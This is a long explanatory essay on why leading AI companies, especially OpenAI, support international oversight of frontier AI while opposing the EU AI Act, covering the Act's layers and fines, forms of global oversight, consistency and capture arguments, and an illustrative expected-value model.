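# Supporting International AI Oversight While Opposing Regional Rules

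## The two positions and the rules they concern

Since 2023, several companies that build the most capable AI systems have asked governments for international oversight of those systems. The same companies have resisted binding regional laws, above all the European Union's 2024 AI Act. International oversight loosely means any arrangement among states to set standards for frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), inspect them, or slow their development.

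People disagree about how to interpret companies' support for international AI oversight alongside their opposition to regional rules. Some see the two positions as consistent because a danger that crosses borders needs international rules. Others suspect the companies of supporting a nonexistent global regulator to delay regulation by an existing regional one. Still others reject the choice between global and regional rules because they think global rules start as regional ones. The debate took its current form over ten days in May 2023.

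### Ten days in May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also testified (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman asked for regulation and suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities (The Washington Times, 2023). According to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023), the licensing body could be American or global and would be able to revoke licences. The law firm Pillsbury notes that Altman and Marcus also backed an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

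The licensing that Altman requested in Washington was in one respect stricter than the European law that OpenAI was about to criticise. A company that needs a licence may not proceed until an official agrees, while the AI Act, as the EU later adopted it, requires no such permission for a model.

Six days later, OpenAI set out the international part in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post signed by Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for future systems far more capable than humans in most fields. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely companies deployed their systems, and set security requirements.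 The three also floated a joint project run by major governments and an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year. They hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make enforcement practical.

Altman and his co-signatories also wrote in the post that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They judged the risks of the systems of 2023 to be in line with those of other internet technologies. They wanted the authority to focus on existential risk and leave to individual countries questions such as what an AI may say.

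On 24 May, on the sidelines of an event at University College London, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had many criticisms of the draft AI Act. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, quotes him as saying, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating". Altman added that there were "technical limits to what's possible". His complaint was about the draft's "high risk" category, which might have covered ChatGPT and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and subjected them to extra safety requirements. OpenAI held that its general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk, and had already argued this to EU officials in a 2022 paper. Altman also called the law "not inherently flawed" and said that the details mattered.

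Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for industry, replied on Twitter the next day that "there is no point in attempting blackmail", according to an AFP report in Malay Mail. He also pointed to a voluntary pact that would help companies prepare before the law took effect. He told Reuters that Europe's rules served the security and well-being of its citizens and "cannot be bargained". On 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) called this a U-turn.

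Whether Altman's remark was a bargaining move depends on how it was meant. Taken literally, it meant that OpenAI would try to comply and would withdraw only if it could not. Breton took it as a bargaining move, and another of Altman's comments that week lends this reading some support. Altman told Reuters that the draft "would be overregulating" but that OpenAI had heard legislators were going to pull it back. Someone who expects a text to soften has a reason to say publicly what will happen if it does not. It also counts against the literal reading that Altman, in the remarks Perrigo reported, named no specific requirement that OpenAI was technically unable to meet. On the other hand, Altman was objecting only to one classification in one draft, and told an audience in Munich the same week that regulators should be proactive about AI.

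### The AI Act in layers

The adopted law has a separate chapter for general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots). It does not treat such a model as high-risk merely because someone might put it to a risky use. This gives the law five layers, and a company can fall under several at once.

The top category covers practices that the Act bans outright, including AI systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways or score them unfairly in ways that threaten their rights. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. A provider of an ordinary image generator breaks the new rule if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it.

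The tier below the banned uses covers high-risk uses, which are classified by the job a system does. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the sensitive areas. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices forms a second group. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep documentation and show that the system conforms to the law before they sell it.

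The transparency duties are lighter and apply much more widely. Companies must tell chatbot users that they are talking to a machine, label deepfakes, and mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect.

The remaining two layers apply to models themselves, whatever anyone later builds with them. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for authorities and for the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations).

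The Act places extra duties on providers of systemic-risk models, a category it presumes to start at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and must assess and reduce the large-scale risks it creates. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists serious-incident reporting and adequate cybersecurity. The risks the European Commission names include chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control over the AI itself. OpenAI's post of 22 May raises similar concerns, and the two positions meet most directly on these duties.

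Enforcement is split. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models everywhere in the EU. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office sole charge of two further groups: systems whose maker, or a company in the same corporate group, also made the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT belongs to the first group, since OpenAI makes both the product and the model. National authorities keep some sensitive areas even there, among them critical infrastructure and AI for police and courts. (A separate supervisor watches the EU's own institutions.)

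The table below lists the fines from *Article 99* of the Act and the European Commission's *Article 101*, and the dates from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Layer | Main enforcer | Maximum fine for a large company | State of play in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | National authorities; AI Office for its own groups of systems | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | In application since February 2025; the new bans since 2 December 2026 |
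| High-risk uses | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | €15 million or 3% | Not yet in application: December 2027 for the listed uses, August 2028 for regulated products |
| Transparency | National authorities; AI Office for its own groups of systems | €15 million or 3% | In application since August 2026; the deadline for marking the output of older systems passed on 2 December 2026 |
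| All general-purpose models | AI Office | €15 million or 3% | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Systemic-risk models | AI Office | €15 million or 3% | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

In each case the maximum fine is the higher of the two figures. Both percentages exceed the fixed sums once turnover passes €500 million, so the fixed sums are irrelevant to the biggest developers. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine for breaking the rules on models would be €300 million.

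A transition period for older models complicates the last two rows. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* explains, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) still advised clients in August 2026 to check which of their models qualify for the later deadline. For newer models, the duties were binding for a year before the Commission could punish a breach. The European Commission says that during that year most of the relevant providers signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document they can follow to show compliance, and that the AI Office held technical talks with them.

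The high-risk category, which provoked the remark about leaving Europe, still imposes no obligations in December 2026, while the duties on frontier models already apply and can be enforced. Where a company is headquartered makes no difference. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission's powers extend to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and names OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among them.

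### What international oversight can mean

Support for "international oversight" can commit a company to almost anything or almost nothing, because the phrase covers arrangements of very different strength.

The mildest form of international oversight is shared research. Governments pool what they know about the capabilities and dangers of AI, perhaps through a panel of scientists, and nobody has to change anything as a result. Common standards go further. States or expert bodies agree on how developers should test a model or what they should report, but the agreement has force only where a national law, a contract or a company's own policy adopts it. International civil aviation works roughly this way, with states negotiating the standards together and each enforcing them at home.

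Under mutual recognition, a test that one country's regulator accepts also counts in another country. American and European medicines regulators do this with inspections of drug factories. An AI developer could similarly evaluate a model once and file the results in Washington, Brussels and Tokyo, avoiding a lot of duplicated work. But mutual recognition requires at least two of those places to have rules that call for a test, so a company that wants it has to accept regional or national law.

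Inspection lets an outside body examine an AI model for itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what this can involve within the EU. Officials evaluating a general-purpose model may demand its source code, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, bring in independent experts, and require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. An international inspectorate would need similar powers, plus the consent of the states where the developers and their data centres are.

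The strongest form of international oversight is a body or treaty with the authority to slow development by capping the growth of capabilities or halting a project. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states cut their production of ozone-destroying chemicals on a fixed schedule, is a partial precedent. However, chemical production is much easier to measure than growth in AI capability, and OpenAI did not say how to measure the annual rate it had in mind.

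The authority OpenAI proposed in its 22 May post would have more power than the IAEA, to which OpenAI compares it. IAEA inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. If they find a breach, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, but it cannot shut down a plant. OpenAI's proposed authority could restrict deployment, which puts it well above inspection and near the top of the scale.

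Whether international oversight competes with regional rules also depends on which form of oversight a company has in mind. Shared research doesn't replace any law, and common standards can feed into the AI Act as easily as into any other statute. Only an authority with real powers over developers could plausibly make a regional regulator of frontier models redundant. Even that authority would leave most of the AI Act in place, because a body devoted to existential risk would not regulate hiring software or deepfake labels.

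### Consistency, sincerity and soundness

Critics who compare Washington and London often use the word "hypocrisy". The word combines three charges, about logic, motive and policy. Each needs its own evidence, and a company can be guilty of one without being guilty of the others.

Logical consistency is the easiest to establish. Two positions are consistent if someone could hold both without contradiction, and the usual way to show this is to find a principle from which both follow. OpenAI's post offers such a principle, which is to regulate systems above a high threshold strictly and leave those below it mostly alone. Anyone who believes this can call for an international inspectorate and also object to a draft law that might have classed GPT-4 as high-risk. But this is a weak test, because with enough ingenuity one can find a principle afterwards to fit nearly any pair of positions. The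 test is harder to pass when the principle has to stay fixed. If a company that invoked the threshold later opposed a regional law that applied only to models above it, the threshold could no longer explain the opposition, and the company would need to give a different reason.

The company is sincere if it would accept the oversight it asks for when a government offers it. Public statements are poor evidence of this. In May 2023 no state was about to create an international AI agency, so OpenAI risked nothing by asking for one, whereas the AI Act was in the last stages of negotiation and would bring real duties. A company's conduct is better evidence, including what its lobbyists ask for in private, how it responds when a binding text arrives, and whether it takes on any of the proposed obligations early. Even then the answer may be mixed, because a company's safety researchers can sincerely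 support a proposal that its lobbyists find useful for other purposes.

Neither finding settles whether the policy is sound, because a company's motives don't determine whether the rule it recommends is good. Soundness depends on facts such as how soon an international authority could exist, whether regional laws would hasten or hinder it, and what burdens those laws would impose and what harms they would prevent in the meantime. The interim is awkward even for a consistent and sincere company, because frontier models are already on the market and no international authority exists to inspect them. In 2023, OpenAI proposed that companies begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what a future international agency might require, and that individual countries then put those requirements into effect. The AI Act's duties on systemic-risk models, which bind developers in all 27 member states, look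 much like that second stage.

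## The case that the positions are consistent

People who see no contradiction in the companies' stance make two arguments. The argument from scope is that only the most capable systems need special oversight, so a law that covers many more systems is a mistake no matter who passes it. The argument from level is that an international body should deal with worldwide dangers and leave local harms to local law. A person can accept either argument without the other, and each gives a company a different reason to object to the AI Act.

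### The argument from scope

OpenAI based the high threshold in its May 2023 post on the argument from scope, both to spare small developers and for safety. It cautioned governments not to "water down the focus" on the most powerful systems by holding far weaker technology to similar standards. If that is right, a broad law can make the world less safe as well as poorer, because regulators have few people who can evaluate a frontier model, and a broad law gives those people a lot of other work.

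Altman put the idea more simply in a tweet reproduced in *AI #13* (2023), an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter. He wrote that solar panels aren't dangerous, so regulating them is not that important, but that nuclear plants are dangerous. Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about AI causing human extinction, thought the OpenAI framework "an excellent place to begin". The newsletter also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of extinction for much longer, as calling the proposal "straightforwardly not the move for regulatory capture" (the shaping of rules to serve the industry). Mowshowitz agreed because the harshest rules would fall on the leading companies, including OpenAI. But he also expected any real regulation to disadvantage newcomers to some degree, regardless of intent.

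A week earlier, in *AI #12*, Mowshowitz had compared Altman's request for frontier licensing with a European draft that, by his account, would effectively ban open-source models and ban developers from letting other companies' software call their models. The adopted Act contains no such bans, but the comparison still explains why someone could support what Altman said in Washington and sympathise with what he said in London without seeing a contradiction.

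OpenAI was still making the argument in 2026. Its head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that frontier safety rules should bind "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" and leave startups and small developers alone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared proposals by Altman and the leaders of OpenAI's main rivals, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and found that all three aimed at the small class of models powerful enough to create catastrophic or strategic risk.

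One early objection was that the threshold was so high that it covered nothing. Jabberwocking's *Should AI be regulated?*, a blog post from May 2023, pointed out that Altman's "superintelligence" meant something well beyond human-level AI, and concluded that in practice he wanted no regulation. Bryson (2023), in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, read the passage about models below the threshold in the same way. This is a fair reading of OpenAI's post alone, which said that society's likely approaches to the systems of 2023 seemed appropriate. It fits Altman's Senate testimony less well, because he had asked for licensing without waiting for superintelligence. It fits OpenAI's 2026 position even less well, because Lehane called for mandatory national rules on existing laboratories.

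Another objection is that models below the frontier can also be dangerous. A December 2023 article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, argued that only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, while models trained with about a tenth as much compute already posed significant safety and cybersecurity risks. This objection concerns where the threshold should be, and a company that sincerely sets it too high is mistaken but not inconsistent.

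A more basic limit of the scope argument is that it doesn't favour any particular regulator. A European law that covered only frontier models would satisfy it completely. A narrow international mandate also doesn't require narrow regional law. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* calls for a world body that deals only with catastrophic risk, and leaves out privacy, bias and market regulation on the grounds that states will not agree on them. That is very close to OpenAI's division of labour. Yet Bayer wants the EU to found the body, and would let the EU and other regions adopt more ambitious norms under it. A company that supports a narrow global body therefore needs a further argument to justify opposing a regional law.

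### The argument from level

One argument that the positions are consistent concerns the level at which AI is regulated. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that compatible international standards will be necessary because models and expertise move between countries, and a failure in one country could do harm far beyond it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he told reporters in May 2026 that AI to some extent transcends traditional trade issues, and that OpenAI would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member.

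One problem for a regional regulator is enforcing its rules against developers abroad. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that the AI Act applies its full set of duties to open models that pose systemic risk. But it adds that enforcement depends on the developer being under European jurisdiction, and the Chinese developers of DeepSeek and Qwen are not. The Act's worldwide scope on paper does little to help, because Europeans can download an open model's weights from anywhere, and the AI Office would struggle to inspect a laboratory in China or collect a fine from it.

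The other problem is competition. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reported in June 2026 that Amodei and Hassabis both said a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. At the same time, Altman called for an international body whose tasks would include "slowing frontier development when needed". A region that slows its own suppliers faces the same problem as a company that slows itself, because rivals elsewhere continue. An agreement that included the American and Chinese governments could avoid this.

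These two problems are serious for a regional limit on the pace of development, which does little unless nearly everyone observes it, but much less serious for testing and incident reporting. If the AI Office requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities and the developer finds and fixes one, people in Brazil and Japan benefit too, even though their governments did not require the testing.

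The argument for leaving some rules to individual countries is the easier half to accept. OpenAI's example was what an AI may say. Countries disagree about that because their histories and politics differ, and most of the consequences stay within the country that makes the choice, so there is little to gain from a single world rule and a good deal to lose.

### The matching principle and Europe

The argument from level draws on an older idea from the economics of federal states, the "decentralisation theorem" that Wallace Oates set out in 1972. In his approach, as *Optimal fiscal federalism* summarises it, a central government tends to provide the same thing everywhere, even in places that want something different, while a local government neglects how its choices affect its neighbours. If there are no such spillovers, the local government does better.

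Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, turned this into advice that governments should provide services at the lowest level "that encompasses spatially the benefits and costs". A town can run its own parks, but the national government should provide defence. He said that the question of which level should do what covered regulation as well as spending. The American legal scholars Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey applied the idea to pollution in a 1996 article. Under what they called the matching principle, the area that a source of pollution affects should determine which level of government regulates it. A state would regulate pollution in a lake within its borders, but not an acid cloud that drifts over five states. Butler and Macey mostly used the principle to argue for moving power from Washington to the states.

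Dennis, Clare and colleagues at Oxford did something similar for AI in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (2024). They assessed how strongly four factors push states to cooperate in each of nine policy areas: harm that crosses borders, companies moving to wherever the rules are weakest, countries that lack the capacity to regulate alone, and the need for systems and rules to work together. They found strong benefits from international governance in model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management, oversight of companies that supply computing power, and ways of tracing where content came from. The benefits were lower or mixed in areas such as data privacy and bias. The companies draw roughly the same line, although tracing content has little to do with catastrophe and would fall outside the authority OpenAI had in mind.

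The principle supports a global body for catastrophic risk from frontier models, but it mostly doesn't support opposing the EU's rules on those models. Oates compared governments that already exist and can act. If nobody has set up the global body, the choice is between the EU, smaller jurisdictions and no one. The EU fits the principle best of these, because its 27 members contain more of the people a dangerous model could hurt than France or Germany does alone.

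The theory also predicts that a jurisdiction will tend to require too little of a safeguard when it pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. On that reasoning, the EU's rules on frontier models are likely to be too weak for the world as a whole. A company can reply that the rules are too strict, because some of the costs also fall abroad, on American developers and their customers, and European legislators have little reason to count them. The reply may be correct, but it depends on showing that the rules' costs outside Europe are larger than their safety benefits there, which can't be established from the matching principle.

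If regulation should match how far a harm spreads, local harms should be regulated below the EU level. When an employer in Lisbon uses a biased hiring tool, the people it harms are mostly in Portugal, which suggests that Portuguese law should govern it. The usual case for an EU-wide rule on hiring software is that 27 different national laws would obstruct trade, an argument that doesn't depend on how far the harm spreads.

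Economists and lawyers have also found limits in the principle itself. Oates called his prescriptions guidelines and warned that applying them to the EU is more complicated. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, showed that larger spillovers can weaken the case for centralising when local governments would provide more than the centre would, because their neighbours benefit from the extra. Similarly, if a world body could agree only on light AI testing while the EU demanded thorough testing, everyone might be better off if the EU kept responsibility for testing. The legal scholar Daniel Esty, writing about environmental law in the New York University Law Review, thought that how governments regulate generally matters much more than where.

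Another difficulty is who would run the global body. Axios found that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, instead of a patchwork of US state rules or rival national regimes. Such a body might reach as far as the danger does, but most of the people it affected would have no vote in choosing the government that led it. Altman seems aware of this. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in a July 2026 Financial Times article he argued both for a US-led forum and against letting any single country dominate the technology. How these two positions could be reconciled depends on how much say the other members would get.

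### When opposing a regional rule makes sense

A company that accepts all this and sincerely wants a global regime still has to decide what to do about the regional rule it faces. A small calculation helps show what the company would have to believe to oppose that rule.

Let R be the net benefit of the regional rule (negative if the rule does more harm than good) and G the value of a global regime. Let p be the chance that the global regime comes about without the regional rule, and q the chance that it comes about with it. Without the rule, the expected benefit is p × G. With the rule, it is R + q × G. Opposing the rule makes sense only if the first is larger, which means:

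(p − q) × G > R

The left side is the expected benefit lost if the rule makes a global regime less likely, and it is negative if the rule makes one more likely. With G = 100 and p = 0.10, the expected benefit without the rule is 10 in every case.

| The regional rule | R | q | (p − q) × G | Expected benefit with the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, and helps the global regime along | 2 | 0.12 | −2 | 14 | Support |
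| Harmful, though it helps the global regime along | −5 | 0.12 | −2 | 7 | Oppose |
| Useful, but crowds out the global regime | 2 | 0.05 | 5 | 7 | Oppose |

The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured any of these quantities. But the example shows two different reasons for opposition that public statements tend to mix. In the second case, the company opposes the rule because the rule does harm. In the third, it agrees that the rule is good but opposes it because legislators who have a regional law may lose interest in a treaty.

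A mildly harmful rule can still deserve support. If R is −1 and q is 0.12, the expected benefit is 11 with the rule and 10 without it. Someone who wants a global regime therefore can't justify opposing a regional law just by showing that it is clumsy. They also have to show that its harm exceeds the expected benefit of making a global regime more likely.

The condition also limits the crowding-out argument. Since q cannot fall below zero, the expected loss from crowding out can never exceed p × G. If p is 0.01 instead of 0.10, that ceiling is 1, so no amount of crowding out could justify opposing a rule worth 2. A company that thinks a global regime is very unlikely therefore has little reason to oppose EU rules on these grounds.

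The calculation is different for people who think the stakes are enormous. If G is 10,000, a drop in the chance of a global regime from 10% to 9.9% reduces expected value by 10, five times the benefit of a rule worth 2. A rise from 10% to 10.1% adds 10, which would justify accepting a rule that did almost that much harm. For someone who sees AI as a threat to human survival, the direct merits of a regional law hardly matter compared with whether it helps or hinders a global regime.

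OpenAI's statements suggest that some laws help bring about international oversight. In the 2023 post, individual countries would put the future agency's requirements into effect as a second step. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, described laws in California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a national standard and then for a US-led global framework. That amounts to claiming that q is higher than p for American state laws. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* likewise treats domestic and international regulation as parts of one programme. The programme starts with domestic risk assessments before frontier training runs and builds an international agency in stages, partly from a network of national AI safety institutes.

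A company that believes this about California's rules needs a reason to believe the opposite about the EU's. It might argue, for example, that European law has less in common with the regime the US government would accept. Without such a reason, the company has to rely on R and argue that the European rule itself does harm. Altman made that kind of argument in May 2023 when he complained about the "high risk" label. He did not say that European law would get in the way of a treaty. Perrigo reported that in London that day Altman also said he wanted "something between the traditional European approach and the traditional U.S. approach", which is an objection to details.

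The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Time.** A regional rule can start working years before a global regime does, and the benefits of those years don't appear in a single figure for R.
- **Overlap.** Adding R to G assumes that each keeps its full value if both exist. If the global body later runs the same tests, part of R disappears or turns into duplicated cost.
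- **The quality of the global regime.** G is not fixed. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, warn that a central institution may be slow and brittle, and that strict rules make it harder to get states to join. A regional law might also improve the later regime by training inspectors, or damage it by fixing a poor standard.
- **Whose benefit counts.** A developer pays the compliance costs, while most of the safety goes to other people. If it works out R from its own accounts, nearly every rule will look harmful.
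- **Amendment.** Companies can ask legislators to change a rule as well as to pass or drop it, and a rule with R = −5 may be two clauses away from R = 2.

Whose benefit counts is probably the most damaging question for the companies' case. The condition describes what someone acting in the public interest should do, so a company that meets it by counting only its own costs and benefits has merely shown that the rule is expensive for the company.

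### Regulating uses or regulating models

Some arguments that companies have used against the AI Act are inconsistent with support for international oversight. The clearest example is the slogan that governments should regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves.

In November 2023, the EU's negotiators were deciding whether the AI Act should place duties on general-purpose models. Fortune's *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debate* (2023) reported that France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for these models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, made an argument of principle, writing that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reposted. Mensch compared language models to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, and governments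 ban the malware rather than regulate C. He saw nothing in the behaviour of language models that called for a different approach.

The engine comparison has some appeal, because most harm from a general-purpose model depends on how someone uses it, and the builder of a medical tool knows more about patients than the developer of the underlying model. But if regulators should govern uses rather than models, that applies to every regulator, including an international inspectorate that examines the weights of frontier models regardless of their intended use. So a company cannot consistently tell the EU that models are the wrong thing to regulate and also ask the world's governments to inspect them.

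Mensch's position is internally consistent. So is that of the AI researcher François Chollet, whom Willison quoted the same week. Chollet compared limits on the size or compute of models to size caps on databases, and thought them pointless. Neither man calls for frontier oversight in the quoted passages. The conflict arises when a company or trade association argues for such oversight to one audience and uses Mensch's or Chollet's argument with another.

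*OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed a 2022 paper in which OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not a high-risk system "by itself", though customers could use its capabilities in high-risk ways. That claim about GPT-3 is compatible with inspecting much stronger models later. But according to Inquirer's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations*, OpenAI also argued that the strictest requirements should apply only to companies that deliberately set out to use AI for high-risk purposes, and not to those that only build general-purpose systems. This argument applies however capable the model is, so as a general principle it would exempt even a superintelligence from the strictest rules if its developer had no particular use in mind. The most charitable reading is that OpenAI meant it only for the Act's high-risk category, which legislators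 had designed around uses.

A company can avoid the conflict by supporting regulation of uses below a threshold and of the models themselves above it. It must then give up the claim that models are never the right target and explain why very capable models are unlike C. The best reason is that some of their dangers arise before any customer uses them. Thieves could steal the weights, or a model could break into another organisation's systems while its developer is still testing it. In September 2026, Lehane asked for a duty to notify the victims of such break-ins during development or evaluation, and a law about uses would have trouble covering those incidents.

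The combined position still has a drawback for models below the threshold. If a law exempts these models, the duties move to the businesses that build on them, as the article in Verfassungsblog pointed out. A small firm that sells a hiring tool based on someone else's model would be responsible for flaws that only the model's developer can properly find and repair.

Mensch had softened his position by March 2025, when he told an interviewer that regulation was "in a workable state", though he still thought the Act premature and too focused on technology (Bertuzzi 2025). Even so, his earlier principle and OpenAI's threshold imply nearly opposite judgments of the law the EU adopted. Someone who wants to regulate uses should accept the Act's rules on high-risk uses and reject its duties on models. Someone who wants to regulate the frontier should object to the duties on ordinary models but welcome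 strict duties on the most capable ones, unless the argument from level gives them a reason to want those duties elsewhere. A company that opposes both the rules on uses and those on frontier models cannot justify this with either principle alone.

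## The case that the positions are opportunistic

Critics explain a company's opposition to both kinds of rule by arguing that AI companies endorse whatever regulation will cost them least, fight whatever will cost them most, and choose their principles afterwards.

Two Brussels campaigners made the charge in June 2023, after reading the white paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the year before. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted about its safety work, but refused as soon as anyone suggested making that work "a regulatory floor". Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, said the company had used the public benefits of AI to hide its financial interest in weaker rules. OpenAI answered that officials had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe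 AI.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates business lobbying in the EU, made the charge against the whole industry in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023). It wrote that technology companies had called for regulation in public but in private had "fiercely resisted" any regulation of foundation models (roughly what the Act calls general-purpose models).

Leufer's version of the argument is the hardest to answer because it does not depend on guessing a company's motives. A company that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities should lose little if the law requires those tests. It can reply that a legal duty also brings paperwork, liability and less freedom to change its methods, but any binding regime, including an international one, would bring the same burdens.

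### How researchers study capture

Academic critics usually discuss this as regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts the view of George Stigler, the economist who formalised the theory, that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more narrowly, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, lobbying for a good law is not capture, and neither is lobbying unsuccessfully for a bad one.

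In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts. Most of the experts worked in the United States, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Asked how companies influence policy, they most often mentioned agenda-setting (steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others), which came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings, came up in 13, influence through universities in 10, and control over information in 9. Most experts worried that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none, but most did not think that companies had already captured US policy.

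These are the opinions of a small group of experts, whom the researchers recruited partly through people they knew. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Without agreement on what regulation is for, it is hard to say when a policy goes against the public interest.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for capture in news articles instead. It listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, hiring former officials and sponsoring research, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation. But the counts depend heavily on which articles the team chose. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection and in 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 articles they identified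 no mechanism in common until they discussed their disagreements. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Many of their instances, such as companies disregarding copyright or privacy law, would count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition only if they also changed a policy.

A third method compares what companies asked for with what they got. Chander did this when she said of OpenAI's 2022 requests, "They got what they asked for". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026) makes the comparison article by article for a package of proposals to loosen EU digital laws, including the AI Act. A match suggests that lobbying had an effect, but legislators may have had their own reasons. France and Germany, for example, wanted lighter rules to help their own AI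 companies.

### Endorsing a distant regime

The simplest way for a company to benefit from calling for global oversight is to do so when nobody can act on the call. The public worries about AI and wants governments to act, so a company appears responsible when it endorses a strict regime that would need the agreement of many states. Legislators become friendlier to the company, and some decide to wait for the better regime, which requires nothing of the company until those states agree.

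The expected cost of endorsing a regulation depends on how much the endorsement raises the chance that it is adopted. Suppose a global licensing regime would cost a company €1 billion, and the company's endorsement raises the chance of such a regime by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected cost is €1 million. If the same endorsement lowers the chance of a €100 million regional law by five percentage points, the company saves €5 million on average. Its expected net gain is €4 million, even though the regime it endorsed would cost ten times as much as the law it hopes to avoid.

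Rémi Bourgeot, an economist at The Conference Board, a business research group, said in 2023 that Altman's support for licences had won him favour with lawmakers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) similarly says that talk of existential risk gave companies access to politicians and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics called OpenAI's April 2026 policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

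The distraction argument applies poorly to the AI Act, because the Act's duties on systemic-risk models address the same dangers that are said to distract from it. A better reply to the wider charge is that companies have an interest in avoiding catastrophe, since their owners and staff would suffer from one too. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day, and conclude that the companies do not trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes the column and suggests that the companies may just want to "cement their market position".

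A company has a real but limited interest in avoiding catastrophe, because it can lose at most what it owns, while a disaster could do far more harm to everyone else. Its self-interest therefore supports some caution, but less than the public would want.

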